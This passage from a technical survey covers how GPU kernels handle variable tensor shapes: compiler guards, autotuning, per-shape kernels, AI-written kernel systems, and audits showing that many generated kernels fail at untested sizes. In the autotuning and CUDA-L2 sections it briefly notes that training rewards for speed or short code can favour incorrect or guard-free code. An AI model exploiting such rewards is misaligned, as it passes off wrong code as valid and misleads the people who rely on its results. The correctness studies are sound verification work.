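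Such a branch may be in PyTorch's own code, which contains many, rather than the user's. Dynamo can also add a guard when two variable dimensions happen to have the same size during tracing, because it assumes they are always equal. A model traced with 16 requests of 16 tokens each could therefore need recompiling when 16 requests of 20 tokens arrive.

When PyTorch can recompile, a guard that is too narrow adds time but doesn't make the answer wrong. Narrow guards are a bigger problem for systems that compile everything in advance. Their engineers can't tell from the source which example inputs would produce graphs that cover every size they need, and a compiler update can change the guards.

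vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, had this problem. It compiles before serving begins and is designed never to recompile during service, so it discarded the guards. vLLM's documentation describes the assumption behind this, which is that no guard restricts the graph to particular shapes. If the assumption fails in the example above, a request of size 2000 runs through path A, which was meant for sizes below 1024. Sakka and colleagues call the practice unsound.

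### Shapes without guards

In 2025 and 2026, PyTorch's developers worked on a second kind of variable size, which can't have guards. They call it *unbacked* because no hint backs it. When the code branches on an unbacked size, the compiler may take only a path that is valid for every permitted size. If there is no such path, compilation stops with an error.

At first these errors were common. Sakka and colleagues reduced them by specifying the general path for many branches inside PyTorch. For example, a program may copy a tensor only if its numbers aren't already stored contiguously in memory. If the compiler can't tell whether they are without adding a guard, it now makes the copy, which wastes some time but is correct. Across 50 open-source models, such changes removed 55% of the errors that came from PyTorch's own code. Another model had needed 31 hand-written statements about its sizes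 and now needs none.

The other obstacle was speed, since in early 2026 unbacked sizes made models in vLLM about 30% slower than ordinary variable sizes did. Sakka (2026), in *Unbacked Dynamic Shapes Shouldn't Be Slower*, traced most of the loss to optimizations that the compiler skipped when it had no hint, even though they needed no guard. For example, the compiler can use a typical batch size to choose a tile size, and a wrong guess makes the kernel slower but not incorrect. In another case, the compiler generated slower code because it could not prove that 12 times a size is larger than the size itself, since the size might be 0. Handling such cases better recovered about 20%.

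By March 2026, Sakka had found that a collection of standard language models and more than 30 models in vLLM ran as fast with one kind of variable size as with the other. The 20% gap that Collins and colleagues measured was between fixed and open dimensions, so the two results don't conflict. Sakka also notes that the standard models didn't depend much on optimizations that require guards. If a model does, the engineer has to supply the missing facts another way.

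### Declaring the range in advance

Sakka and Fu (2026), in *ShapesSpec*, introduced an interface for supplying those facts. The user names a dimension and states what is true of it, such as its range, its divisibility, or its relation to other dimensions. PyTorch (2026) included the interface in version 2.14, released in September, as an experimental feature. A declaration for the row sum might look like this:

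```
B = ShapeVar("B", min=2, max=128)
spec = ShapesSpec(
    ParamsSpec({"x": TensorSpec([B, STATIC])}),    # the number of columns stays fixed
    assumptions=[B % 2 == 0],                      # the batch size is always even
)
```

If a second input had 2 × B + 1 rows, the compiler would use that relation too. Declaring that a dimension is divisible by a given number is enough to allow some of the optimizations that fixed dimensions allow, such as wide loads.

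A declared assumption and an inferred guard can contain the same inequality but have different effects. In the earlier function that branches at 1024, if the user declares sizes from 2 to 128, path A is correct for all of them and the compiler can use it without a guard. If the user declares sizes up to 4096, neither path covers the whole range. Compilation then fails, and an engineer sees the error before the service starts, unless the programmer has marked one path as safe for every size. With an inferred guard, compiling with an example of size 10 succeeds in both cases. The limit at 1024 becomes apparent only when a larger request triggers a recompilation or, if the guards were dropped, produces a wrong answer.

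The drawback is more work for the user, who has to know the range and may need to rewrite code that torch.compile would have handled with a guard and a recompilation. The declared range must also match the actual inputs. Sakka and Fu show how to compile four versions of a function, for batch sizes of 1, 3, more than 100 and anything else. The user has to write a short Python function that tests each input against these conditions and picks the version, because PyTorch doesn't yet provide one.

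A KernelBench problem includes an example input but no declared range of shapes, so a language model writing a kernel for it has to guess the range, much as a compiler does on the first call.

### Padding to standard sizes

An older way to avoid recompilation is to change the input instead of the program. Engineers choose a few standard sizes, often called *buckets*, compile one program for each, and pad each input with dummy values up to the next size. A batch of 9 texts with 33 tokens each might become a batch of 16 with 64 tokens each.

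The GPU also processes the dummy values. The padded batch has 1024 token positions instead of 297, about 3.4 times as many. When Zheng and colleagues ran BERT on both versions with NVIDIA's TensorRT compiler, the padded one took 11.84 milliseconds instead of 4.92, or 2.4 times as long. More buckets would reduce the waste but require more programs. Twenty batch sizes and twenty text lengths make 400 combinations, and Zheng and colleagues report production tasks with tens of thousands of different shapes. An input larger than the largest bucket needs another solution. The program also has to keep the dummy values from affecting the result. Zeros at the end of a row don't change its sum, but in a softmax each zero would add 1 to the sum of exponentials, so the kernel has to mask them.

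### One general graph as the fallback

vLLM relies on a general program with optional specialized ones. According to Govedič, Zou and colleagues, in *Introduction to torch.compile and How It Works with vLLM*, it compiles one graph that accepts any batch size, and operators can request additional versions for particular sizes, such as 1, 2 and 4. Since their sizes are fixed, the compiler can also spend more time choosing the fastest settings for them. vLLM saves the compiled code so that other machines with the same setup can load it.

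This arrangement limits the number of compilations and needs no padding to handle an unexpected batch size, which runs at the speed of the general graph. But if the general graph contains a hidden restriction and vLLM has discarded the guard, the graph can fail, and there is no other version to fall back on. PyTorch's developers therefore want vLLM to use unbacked sizes, and in March 2026 they were planning a gradual move.

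### Compilers built for changing shapes

BladeDISC, which Zheng and colleagues developed at Alibaba, compiles a model once for all shapes. Much of its design concerns *fusion*, the merging of several operations into one kernel so that intermediate results don't pass through the GPU's main memory. Earlier compilers compared concrete sizes to decide which operations to fuse. Zheng and colleagues observed that the decision often depends only on whether two sizes are equal. The output of a softmax always has the same shape as its input, for example, so a compiler can establish that the two match without knowing either size. BladeDISC collects such relations across the whole model and uses them both to choose which operations to fuse and to omit broadcasting code wherever two tensors must have the same shape.

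Knowing which dimensions are equal doesn't help a compiler choose a tile size or a number of threads, because those depend on the dimensions' actual values. BladeDISC therefore compiles several versions of each operation and selects one at run time using fixed rules, whereas an autotuner would time each version.

On two NVIDIA GPUs, the A10 and the T4, BladeDISC ran common models on average 3.5 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch and 1.24 times as fast as XLA. The XLA comparison is more telling here because XLA had the exact dimensions of every input, while BladeDISC compiled without any of them. BladeDISC was also 2.9 times as fast as torch.compile's backend with variable sizes, but that comparison used the 2023 software, and PyTorch's developers have since rewritten much of its handling of variable sizes.

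## How do autotuners and kernel libraries cover many shapes?

BladeDISC chooses among its compiled versions with fixed rules, whereas an *autotuner* runs a kernel with several settings on the target machine, times each run and keeps the fastest setting for the given shape.

### Timing on first use

An autotuned version of the row sum might look like this:

```
winners = {}                                   # empty when the program starts

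autotuned_sum(x):
    rows, cols = x.shape
    key = cols
    if key not in winners:
        for c in [128, 256, 512, 1024]:        # threads per block
            time[c] = median time of tuned_sum(x) with c threads
        winners[key] = the c with the lowest time
    return tuned_sum(x) with winners[key] threads
```

The first call with 4096 columns runs the kernel many times with each of the four *configurations* to find the fastest one. Later calls with 4096 columns look up that configuration, and a call with 8192 columns starts a new round of timing. The number of rows isn't part of the *key*, so going from 32 rows to 33 doesn't trigger new timing.

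Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels in Python, has an autotuner that works this way. The programmer lists the configurations above the kernel and names the arguments that form the key. In an example from Triton's documentation, the two configurations have block sizes of 128 and 1024, and Triton times both whenever the argument `x_size` has a new value. The key usually contains dimensions, but Triton-Ascend, a version for Huawei's Ascend processors, advises programmers to include any other argument that affects which configuration is fastest.

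The choice of key determines how much time goes into tuning. The kernel in Triton's *Matrix Multiplication* tutorial has M, N and K in its key, so every new combination starts a new round of tuning. Suppose a round takes two seconds. In a language model, N and K are typically model dimensions, so tuning for ten weight matrices of different sizes would take 20 seconds for one value of M. M is often the number of tokens. If it can be anything from 1 to 4096, a single weight matrix could need 4096 rounds, which would take more than two hours, and each round would delay the request that triggered it.

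An engineer could leave M out of the key, but then the autotuner would reuse the first winning configuration for every M. In the earlier tile example, tuning on a 1408 by 1536 output selects the square tile. At 1536 by 1536, that tile takes 2.0 units of time, while the larger one takes 1.5. As a compromise, the engineer can round M up to a power of two in the key, which reduces 4096 possible values to 13. This resembles padding to standard sizes, but it rounds only the key, so the GPU processes no dummy values.

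If every configuration is correct at every size, choosing one that doesn't suit the size only makes the kernel slower. But Triton's autotuner compares running times, not outputs, so it can select a configuration that gives wrong results. Suppose a row-sum kernel reads one block of numbers per row, with no loop, and a programmer gives it the two block sizes from Triton's example. On rows of 1000 numbers, the block of 128 would add up only the first 128. The autotuner would probably select it, since it does about an eighth of the work. A speedup reward can likewise favor incorrect code if there is no correctness check.

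The timing runs also modify the kernel's actual output tensors. A kernel that adds its result to a running total would add it again on every repetition, so Triton has options to zero the tensor that holds the total or restore its old contents before each configuration.

Programmers can shorten tuning by timing fewer configurations and by saving the results. They can give Triton a function that discards unsuitable configurations, or a model that predicts running times, and Triton then times only the most promising ones. For matrix multiplication, NVIDIA provides a tool that takes M, N, K and a type of GPU and returns a list of configurations with an estimated running time for each. Triton doesn't save timings to disk by default, so a restarted program has to tune again. Triton-distributed, an extension for programs that use several GPUs, does save them, and it discards them when the hardware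 or software version changes.

Autotuning also makes a program less predictable. If two configurations are almost equally fast, the autotuner may choose a different one on the next run. A different tile size can change the order in which a kernel adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. According to Gemfury's *triton heuristics*, a copy of part of PyTorch's source code, PyTorch turns off one kind of autotuning when a user asks for deterministic results.

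### Settings tuned in advance

A library's users don't have to wait for tuning if someone has already done it. FFPA, a library of attention kernels, includes a command that times configurations and writes the fastest ones to a file for each type of GPU. Later calls load the current GPU's file if it exists. The command tunes for a batch size of 1 and 32 attention heads unless the user specifies other values, and the documentation suggests changing them when a deployment uses a different shape.

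vLLM does something similar for mixture-of-experts models, which are models with many sub-networks, like Qwen3-30B-A3B. It has tuned settings for some hardware and uses a default configuration elsewhere. Vultr's *kernel backends*, a guide from a hosting company, describes a case in which the tuned settings were missing. vLLM had none for the 8-bit version of its kernel on NVIDIA's B200, so it logged a warning and used the default. Vultr tells users to ignore the warning because performance is still strong, though it gives no measurements.

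The same guide describes a crash that no default setting could fix. The general kernel in vLLM 0.16.0 worked only for models whose sub-networks are sorted into groups, as in DeepSeek-V3. Models without groups, such as MiniMax M2.5, crashed, and Vultr advised users of those models to install an older version of vLLM.

### One source compiled for each shape

*DeepGEMM* handles a new shape by recompiling its source with the new dimensions as constants. The source is short. An early version had a single core kernel function of about 300 lines. An April 2026 update made compilation faster, according to *DeepGEMM*'s release notes.

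The library can't run a program on the wrong shape as long as it looks up programs by every dimension the compiler treated as a constant. DeepSeek's engineers tested the library on all the shapes their V3 and R1 models might use for inference, so their speed measurements cover those two models. The library's correctness at other shapes depends on the source code that all shapes share, which those tests also exercised.

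### AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing tiles

A table of tuned settings covers only the shapes that someone has timed, while a rule can calculate a setting for any shape. Writing a good rule may take experts months. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, automates this work. It uses Gemini language models to propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically and develops the best ones further.

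Google DeepMind's engineers applied AlphaEvolve to a matrix-multiplication kernel used in training Gemini on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. AlphaEvolve could change only the rule that chooses a tile size from the matrix dimensions. The arithmetic stayed the same, so a bad rule could make the kernel slow but not give it a wrong answer. The system scored each rule by measuring the kernel's running time on real TPUs.

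The engineers collected input shapes from the kernel's users. They gave AlphaEvolve half of these to optimize for and kept the other half to test whether the rule generalized. The resulting rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule, and Google DeepMind (2025) reports that this reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. If the 23% also holds when shapes are weighted by the time spent on them, the kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time before the change.

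Testing on the held-out half gives better evidence about other shapes than testing on the tuning set alone. But both halves came from the same users at the same time, so the test shows only that the rule works for shapes like those. A later model with different proportions might need another rule. The 23% is also an average over all the kernels, with no separate figure for the held-out half, so it doesn't show whether the two halves differed or whether the new rule is slower on some shapes.

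Later work has adapted the method to ordinary processors. *Waypoint* (2026) describes a search that starts from six hand-picked sets of tiling rules, including one based on cache sizes and another on the proportions of the matrices. OpenEvolve, an evolutionary search program, mutates and combines these sets and compares each candidate with the best tile sizes that an exhaustive search of an analytical model found for shapes from language-model inference. The aim is a rule that takes much less time than the exhaustive search.

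### CUDA-L2's thousand kernels

In *CUDA-L2*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach and produced a separate kernel for every size they considered. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write half-precision matrix multiplications for NVIDIA's A100. The matrix dimensions M, N and K each had one of ten values (64, 128, 256, 512, 1024, 2048, 4096, 8192, 12288 and 16384), which gives 1,000 combinations.

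The table shows the average speedup over four alternatives, from PyTorch's standard function to an autotuner that times up to 100 of NVIDIA's kernels for each size and keeps the fastest. Kernels ran back to back in the "continuous" tests and at random intervals, as they might on a server, in the "intermittent" tests.

| Alternative | Continuous | Intermittent |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's standard function | 22.0% | 28.7% |
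| cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library | 19.2% | 26.0% |
| cuBLASLt, using NVIDIA's first suggestion | 16.8% | 22.4% |
| cuBLASLt, autotuned | 11.4% | 15.9% |

The comparison with the autotuner matters most here because both methods had the exact dimensions. In the continuous tests, the generated kernel was faster at 793 of the 1,000 sizes, and a library could use NVIDIA's kernel at the other 207.

One of the kernels shows the benefit of tailoring code to a fixed size. For M = 8192, N = 512 and K = 2048, the model chose tiles with 160 rows. Because 8192 isn't a multiple of 160, it padded the matrix with zeros to 8320 rows. This increased the number of rows by 1.6%, but the kernel was 15.2% faster than a version of NVIDIA's autotuned library. With 128-row tiles it was only 0.4% faster, and with 256-row tiles it was 15.7% slower.

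The simple model of rounds explains this fairly well. The A100 has 108 processors. Assume that the tiles are 128 columns wide, and that a tile of 128 rows takes one unit of time:

| Rows per tile | Tiles | Rounds | Time per round | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 256 | 3 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 160 | 208 | 2 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 256 | 128 | 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The order of the three totals matches the measurements. A general kernel could also use 160-row tiles if it masked the last one, so this gain comes from choosing a setting for a known size and doesn't require hardcoding the dimension.

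Su and colleagues carefully checked correctness at the 1,000 sizes they covered. They multiplied random matrices of zeros and ones and required exact results wherever the correct answer was below 2048, since half precision can represent every integer in that range. They also used a tool that detects reads and writes outside a tensor. But they report no results for other sizes, and the training reward included a penalty for longer code. Guards and fallbacks make code longer, so the penalty favored leaving them out.

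The paper describes the grid as covering the sizes in widely used models such as Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek, but some sizes are missing. The output in the earlier *DeepGEMM* example has 7168 columns, which isn't one of the ten values. The number of tokens, M, is a bigger difficulty. The routing layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has N = 128 and K = 2048, both in the grid, but M was 6 in the sample call. To use one of the thousand kernels, a program would have to pad the 6 rows to 64. The grid contains only seven of the possible token counts from 1 to 4096. The rest require padding, more kernels or a general library.

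### CAKE's path from one shape to a family

*CAKE* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats that addition as a separate stage. CAKE is a system from NVIDIA and Carnegie Mellon University in which AI agents write GPU kernels in an intermediate language. Its compiler checks each kernel for errors and estimates its speed before the kernel runs. In the reported experiments, the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

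The agents start with one shape at a time. In a typical experiment, they worked on a step of k-means, which sorts points into clusters. The step compares 65,536 points with 1,024 cluster centres, for 32 sets of points at once. The best kernels from each of three runs had a median speed 1.144 times that of a tuned existing implementation. Ye and colleagues search at a single shape because it gives a clear measurement to improve on and allows aggressive specialization. They expect that scoring on many shapes would weaken the signal. That is reasonable, but they don't report a search scored on many shapes from the start. AlphaEvolve did use many shapes from the start and still found a better rule, although its task was much narrower.

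The second stage begins only when there are strong kernels for individual shapes. The agents group these into *shape buckets*, which are ranges of shapes that one kernel can handle well. They then write a *dispatcher*, which checks a list of guards in order and runs the kernel for the first one that matches. If none match, it runs an explicit fallback. For the row sum, a family of three kernels might look like this:

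```
family_sum(x):
    rows, cols = x.shape
    if cols == 4096:                       return sum<4096>(x)
    if cols % 4 == 0 and cols <= 16384:    return wide_sum(x)    # loads four numbers at once
    return tuned_sum(x)                                          # fallback
```

A row of 4096 numbers satisfies both guards. If the programmer reversed their order, every result would still be correct, but `sum<4096>` would never run. Leaving out `cols % 4 == 0` would be worse, because a row of 4098 numbers could then reach `wide_sum` and crash it. Useful tests include rows of 4096, 4098, 4100, 16,384 and 16,388 numbers. A test at 4096 alone would run only one of the three kernels.

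Ye and colleagues require tests of this kind before reporting an average speed. The tests cover representative inputs, held-out inputs, boundaries between buckets, leftover pieces at the end of a tensor, overlapping or missing guards, and the fallback. Slow or incorrect kernels go back to the first stage instead of staying hidden behind the dispatcher.

The engineers must also declare the valid range of shapes before tuning starts. The dispatcher can divide this range into buckets, but nobody can add convenient shapes to the evaluation afterwards. To extend the evaluation, the engineers take further unseen portions of the same source in a fixed order. This prevents them from tuning the dispatcher on the same shapes they use to test whether it generalizes.

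The second stage has its own score, which is the speed of the whole family over a fixed set of shapes, including the dispatcher. Ye and colleagues used it for k-means and for two operations in nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored points closest to a given one. They contributed the results to FlashLib, a library of such algorithms, and measured them on NVIDIA's GB200:

| Operation | Shapes | Average speedup |
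|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, building | 112 | 1.418x |
| Nearest neighbours, searching | 198 | 2.116x |
| K-means | 124 | 1.803x |

None of the 434 shapes gave an incorrect output. The averages are geometric means, the usual choice for ratios, and they weight every shape equally, regardless of how often a user would need it. They also don't separate held-out shapes from the shapes used in tuning.

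These numbers reflect which kernel the dispatcher chose, but they may leave out the time it took to choose. They compare time on the GPU, while a dispatcher normally makes its choice on the CPU before the GPU starts. Measuring only GPU time can change the result substantially. For another CAKE kernel, the speedup was 6.2x when measured across the whole library call and 1.2x when measured on the GPU alone, mainly because the older version launched more separate pieces of GPU work.

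Ye and colleagues warn against comparing the 1.144x speedup for one k-means shape with the 1.803x for the whole family. The two experiments used different machines, shapes, baselines and measurement procedures, and the comparison would imply that supporting 124 shapes made the kernel faster. Measuring how much speed is lost by supporting many shapes would require timing the specialized kernel and the family on the same shape and machine, against the same baseline.

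An average speedup can also hide a slowdown at one shape. CAKE's kernels for small matrix multiplications were on average 1.274 times as fast as the starting point over four shapes, but at one small shape they ran at 0.940 times the starting point's speed. A follow-up search aimed at that shape raised its figure to 1.020 and the average to 1.334. The agents later extended the work to 35 shapes, where running times fell by 18 to 23% on average.

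Each extra kernel also adds guards to test and code to maintain. CAKE therefore uses one kernel for as much of the range as possible and adds another only when the shapes require a substantially different design. Each addition to the dispatcher has to produce a measured gain.

### ForgeStencil's test on slabs

In *ForgeStencil*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to write CUDA kernels for *stencils*, which update each cell of a grid from the cells around it. Weather models and fluid simulations spend much of their time on such updates. The agent wrote kernels for particular combinations of stencil, grid shape and numerical precision. The library has 81 kernels, and the 41 benchmarked combinations use 15 of them. On an A100, the library was faster than the best public alternative in all 37 cases that had one, with an average speedup of 2.08x.

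Chen and colleagues then checked whether the kernels were fitted too closely to the benchmark shapes by comparing speedups on cubes, which the tuning had covered well, with speedups on long slabs and thin rectangular grids, which it hadn't targeted. The average speedup was 4.11x on cubes and 4.04x on the other shapes. In the weakest case, it fell from 3.42x on cubes to 2.70x on thin slabs. Both averages are far above 2.08x, so they evidently come from a different set of comparisons, and the small difference between them is more informative than their size.

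This is good evidence that the library as a whole keeps its advantage on those grids. It is much weaker evidence about whether a kernel specialized to one shape works on another, because the library already contained separate code for slabs. For a simple stencil that reads six neighbours, it sends cubes and slabs to different half-precision kernels. The exact sizes may have been new, but for some stencils the agent had already handled the general shape. A stronger test would use a kind of grid that no branch was written for, or switch off the slab branches and measure the slowdown.

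The result is also a speedup, so it shows only that the library kept its lead over the alternative. The library's absolute efficiency might still have fallen, because the speedup stays the same if both take twice as long per cell on a slab.

Chen and colleagues also tested autotuning alone on two stencils with a 512 by 512 by 512 grid. The autotuner could vary only the launch settings of a simple kernel, and it made the kernel 1.06 to 1.28 times as fast. With the same computing budget, the agent repeatedly rewrote the kernel and measured each version, reaching 2.29 to 2.73 times the simple kernel's speed. A kernel that a language model wrote in one attempt, without feedback, was slower than the simple kernel.

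The autotuner did poorly here partly because it started from a simple kernel, and an autotuner can't invent a better algorithm than the ones in the kernels it has. In CUDA-L2's comparison, the autotuner could choose among up to 100 of NVIDIA's expert kernels, and the generated code was only 11.4% faster on average than the kernel it chose.

### Different claims about unseen sizes

These systems all use known dimensions to make code faster, but they differ in what happens at a size that nobody tuned for:

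| System | What tuning produces | At a new size | Published evidence about new sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triton's autotuner | A setting for each key | Times the settings again | Each new key gets its own measurement |
| *DeepGEMM* | A compiled program for each shape | Compiles another program | Tests on the shapes of DeepSeek's own models |
| AlphaEvolve | A rule for tile sizes | Applies the rule | Half of the collected shapes held out, no separate result |
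| CUDA-L2 | 1,000 kernels | Needs padding or another library | None |
| CAKE | Kernels behind a dispatcher | Uses a matching bucket or the fallback | Held-out and boundary tests, no separate speed |
| ForgeStencil | Kernels with branches by shape | Uses an existing branch | Nearly equal speedups on cubes and untargeted slabs |

AlphaEvolve's claim is the easiest to defend because its rule can't change the answer, so a new shape can affect only speed. In CAKE, a new shape can also expose a wrong guard or a bug in a kernel that was never tested at that size, so the held-out tests have to check outputs as well as times. CUDA-L2 claims speed only at its 1,000 sizes, and its measurements support this.

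A single kernel from CUDA-L2 is much like the winning solution to a benchmark problem with one shape. In CAKE's process, it would be a good result of the first stage, even with every dimension hardcoded. It would still need a guard and a fallback before a library could offer it to users with other shapes.

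## What happens at sizes the test never used?

To write a guard for a specialized kernel, an engineer has to know at which sizes the kernel is correct. A test at one shape shows only whether the kernel is correct at that shape. Several studies from 2026 tested kernels more broadly and found failures at new sizes, with quite different causes.

### Planted errors

*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* tests 24 kernels. Fifteen are correct, and the other nine each contain an error that the author planted, modelled on mistakes that language models are known to make. All nine faulty kernels passed a comparison with the reference at one shape. The author then ran every kernel at varied sizes, such as 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1025, and compared the outputs with a reference computed in 64-bit precision. This test caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. When the author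 added two attention kernels and repeated the test on five types of GPU, the verdicts were the same on each.

Only three of the nine errors depend on shape. The other six kernels are wrong at essentially every size, and the paper attributes their passing the one-shape test to a loose tolerance. One of them computes GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, but omits a factor of one half, so it returns twice the right value. For an input of 1 it returns 1.68 instead of 0.84, an error that would exceed KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01 at any shape. The one-shape test in this study must have been much looser than that, so its nine misses overstate how many errors KernelBench would miss. The three shape-dependent errors are better evidence of what one-shape testing misses, because a tighter tolerance can't reveal an error at a shape where the output is correct.

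Two of those three are in softmax kernels. A Triton kernel handles a row in a block whose length is a power of two, so a row of three numbers goes into a block of four, and the programmer chooses what the kernel puts in the empty place. For softmax the right choice is minus infinity, because its exponential is 0. One of the faulty kernels uses 0, whose exponential is 1. If the row has *p* empty places, the kernel therefore computes

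output_i = exp(x_i) / (exp(x_1) + ... + exp(x_n) + p)

For a row containing 1, 2 and 3, the exponentials add up to 30.2, and the correct outputs are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. With one empty place, the kernel divides by 31.2 and returns 0.087, 0.237 and 0.644. These add up to 0.968, but softmax outputs should add up to 1. A row of 256 numbers fills its block, so *p* is 0 and the error disappears.

This is the softmax kernel mentioned earlier that failed 13 of 30 random cases. It failed none of 10 cases with regular sizes such as 256, but 6 of 10 with small boundary sizes. The smallest failing input was a single row of three numbers.

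The formula suggests why even boundary sizes don't always expose the error. If the row contains 1, 2 and 9, the exponentials add up to about 8,113, so an extra 1 changes the outputs by roughly 0.01%, which few tests would detect. A row with only one number presumably fits a block of length one and has no empty place.

### Which sizes should a test include?

Sarkar (2026), in *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, a companion study, compared seven ways of choosing test inputs. The collection had grown to 10 faulty and 16 correct kernels, and each method ran every kernel eight times. Three of the methods differ only in the sizes they use:

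| Sizes | Faulty runs caught | First softmax error | Second softmax error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular (128, 256, 512) | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixture of regular and boundary | 71% | 25% | 38% |
| Boundary (1, 3, 7) | 78% | 100% | 62% |

None of the three raised a false alarm. Another method also filled the inputs with extreme values, including infinity and NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as 0/0). It caught 99% of the faulty runs but also flagged 94% of the correct ones, because the checking program treated any NaN in the output as an error, even where the reference returned the same NaN. Sarkar therefore recommends boundary sizes as the routine test.

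The tests used several regular sizes but never caught either softmax error. Training a system at 4096 columns and holding out 2048 and 8192 would expose the unchecked row sum, which is wrong at nearly every row length other than 4096. It would not expose the missing mask, because all three sizes are powers of two. Adding a size such as 1025 would expose the missing mask for some input values, and adding 3 or 7 would be more reliable.

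Tests at small sizes can also miss bugs. One faulty attention kernel omits a division by the square root of the head size. Boundary sizes caught this bug in 25% of runs, compared with 50% for the mixture. This may be partly because the missing division changes nothing when the head size is 1. Testing a row of seven numbers also can't show whether a row of 131,072 would fit in shared memory. A sensible set of test sizes includes small odd sizes, a size just above a power of two, and the largest size the deployment allows.

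Since the author planted the errors, the percentages describe the tests and not the error rate of any language model.

### An audit of 2,638 accepted kernels

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* does report rates for real generated kernels. The kernels come from a public collection of training examples released by the Dr. Kernel project, each ending with a Triton kernel meant to replace a PyTorch module. The collection has no separate label for correctness, so the verifier's developers counted a kernel as accepted if the project had recorded a speedup for it. After removing kernels their own software couldn't run or test, they had 2,638.

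Each kernel went through up to ten checks, called gates. These include tests with other input values, other shapes, lower precision, repeated runs, and inputs containing NaN and infinity. Of the 2,638 kernels, 1,639 (62.1%) violated at least one requirement. The developers' copy of KernelBench's ordinary check accepted 1,487 of the kernels that the gates rejected.

Not all of these violations would matter to a user. The developers traced 31 disputed cases by hand and judged 16 kernels broken outright. Eight more had a real fault, but whether it counted depended on the tolerance, and the remaining seven were out of scope. The developers drew this sample before the final filtering, so the proportions are only a rough guide to the 1,639.

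The shape gate, CMP-03, runs each kernel with other batch sizes, lengths and widths. Of the kernels it could test, 420 (18.1%) failed. These make up about a quarter of the 62.1% of kernels that had any violation. According to the developers, removing any one gate other than the NaN and infinity gate lowers that 62.1% by at most five percentage points, or 131 kernels. So at least 289 of the 420 had other faults and would have failed the audit without the shape gate.

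This overlap is expected, because a kernel that returns wrong numbers at every shape also returns them at a new one, so the shape gate counts it. The share of kernels that are right at the tested shape and wrong elsewhere must therefore be below 18.1%, but how far below can't be determined from the published counts.

The audit's strictest figure has even less to do with shape. It counts 1,043 kernels (39.5%) with behavior that would be wrong at any tolerance, such as giving different results on repeated runs. Of these, 868 failed the NaN and infinity gate, typically by returning an ordinary number where the reference returns NaN or infinity. Adding the kernels that reject a new shape would increase the total by only 40. The figure can't be used to estimate shape errors because it leaves out kernels that return wrong numbers at a new shape, where the choice of tolerance is debatable.

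The developers also tested a smaller collection of 213 CUDA kernels from the archive of Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer, an earlier kernel-writing system. Of these, 37 (17%) failed the shape gate, while only one gave wrong values on varied inputs at its own shape. All 213 failed on precision because they accept only 32-bit numbers. Setting precision aside, at most six kernels failed more than one gate, so at least 31 of the 37 failed only when the shape changed. The kernels were the first suitable ones in the archive, not a random sample.

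### What range did the kernels have to cover?

A kernel that fails at a new shape is defective only if someone needs it to work there. The audit took its requirements from a list in *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026), where the shape requirement applies to a declared range. If a kernel's declared range is all matrices whose dimensions are multiples of 16, it has to be correct for all of them, including those that nobody benchmarked. The strict row sum satisfies this requirement if its declared range is 32 by 4096.

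Veit gives the example of an attention kernel for heads of 64, 128 or 256 numbers. At any other head size, such as 96, the kernel must report that the dimension is unsupported rather than return wrong numbers without an error. The proposed test tries the supported sizes and their neighbours, such as 63, 65, 127 and 129.

The kernels in the audit came without declared ranges, so the developers used the reference's range. If the original PyTorch module ran at a new shape, the replacement had to run there too. That standard is reasonable for a drop-in replacement, but it is broader than a task with one fixed shape requires, and the strict row sum fails it.

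The rule also treats similar kernels differently. A module that stores a 4096 by 4096 weight matrix rejects inputs of any other width, so the gate doesn't fail a replacement kernel for not supporting other widths. Softmax has no weights, and its reference accepts any width, so a softmax kernel hardcoded to 4096 columns fails even if the model that uses it never has another width. The 18.1% therefore includes both failures on request dimensions, which would occur in use, and failures on model dimensions, which might never matter. The developers don't report the two separately.

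The shape gate's verdict depends heavily on the reference, as one of the developers' own kernels shows. The kernel took the number of channels from its input without checking that its weights had the same number, and the gate flagged it. The developers added the check to both the kernel and the reference. Because the reference now rejects such inputs, the gate's verdict changed from "failed" to "not applicable." The fix was right, because the operation has no meaning when the two numbers differ. But it left the shape gate applicable to only one of the seven kernels the developers used to show that their gates pass correct code, so those seven are weak evidence that the shape gate raises no false alarms.

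### Errors at the tested shape

Standard tests also miss some errors that can be found without changing the shape. In *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) examined 6,988 AI-written kernels from the same Sakana AI archive, all of which had passed a test with random inputs. They found that 600 (8.6%) were wrong at the shape used in that test.

The program Dirigo picks one position in the output and derives two formulas for the number there, one from the reference and one from the kernel. A solver then searches for input values for which the two formulas give different results. In one example, a kernel sums a column of numbers but omits half of the partial results, then applies GELU. With the benchmark's random inputs, both the full sum and the half sum are well below zero, and GELU turns such numbers into almost exactly 0. The largest difference in 400,000 sampled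 outputs was 0.0005, a twentieth of the tolerance.

This weakens the evidence from Ouyang and colleagues, who got the same verdicts from 100 random inputs as from five, because 100 draws from one distribution can all miss the same error. Dirigo's analysis showed that 1,646 kernels are correct at every output position, apart from rounding, but it also covers only inputs of the shape it analyzed. The unchecked row sum would therefore pass at 32 by 4096.

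### Putting generated kernels into real models

One way to decide which shapes matter is to record the ones that occur. The *FastKernels* recordings came from 11 models handling real requests. Oliaro and colleagues wrapped each model component in code that records the shape, data type and memory layout of every tensor it receives. A separate counter checks that the recorder missed nothing, and for models that serve many requests at once, a simulated scheduler predicts the batch sizes that should appear.

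Testing all of the roughly 87,700 distinct cases would take too long, so the benchmark keeps up to five per operation, choosing the smallest, median and largest first and then the most frequent. This left 582 cases. Five cases cover nearly all of the shapes for many operations, but only a tiny sample for operations whose shapes vary with the number of tokens.

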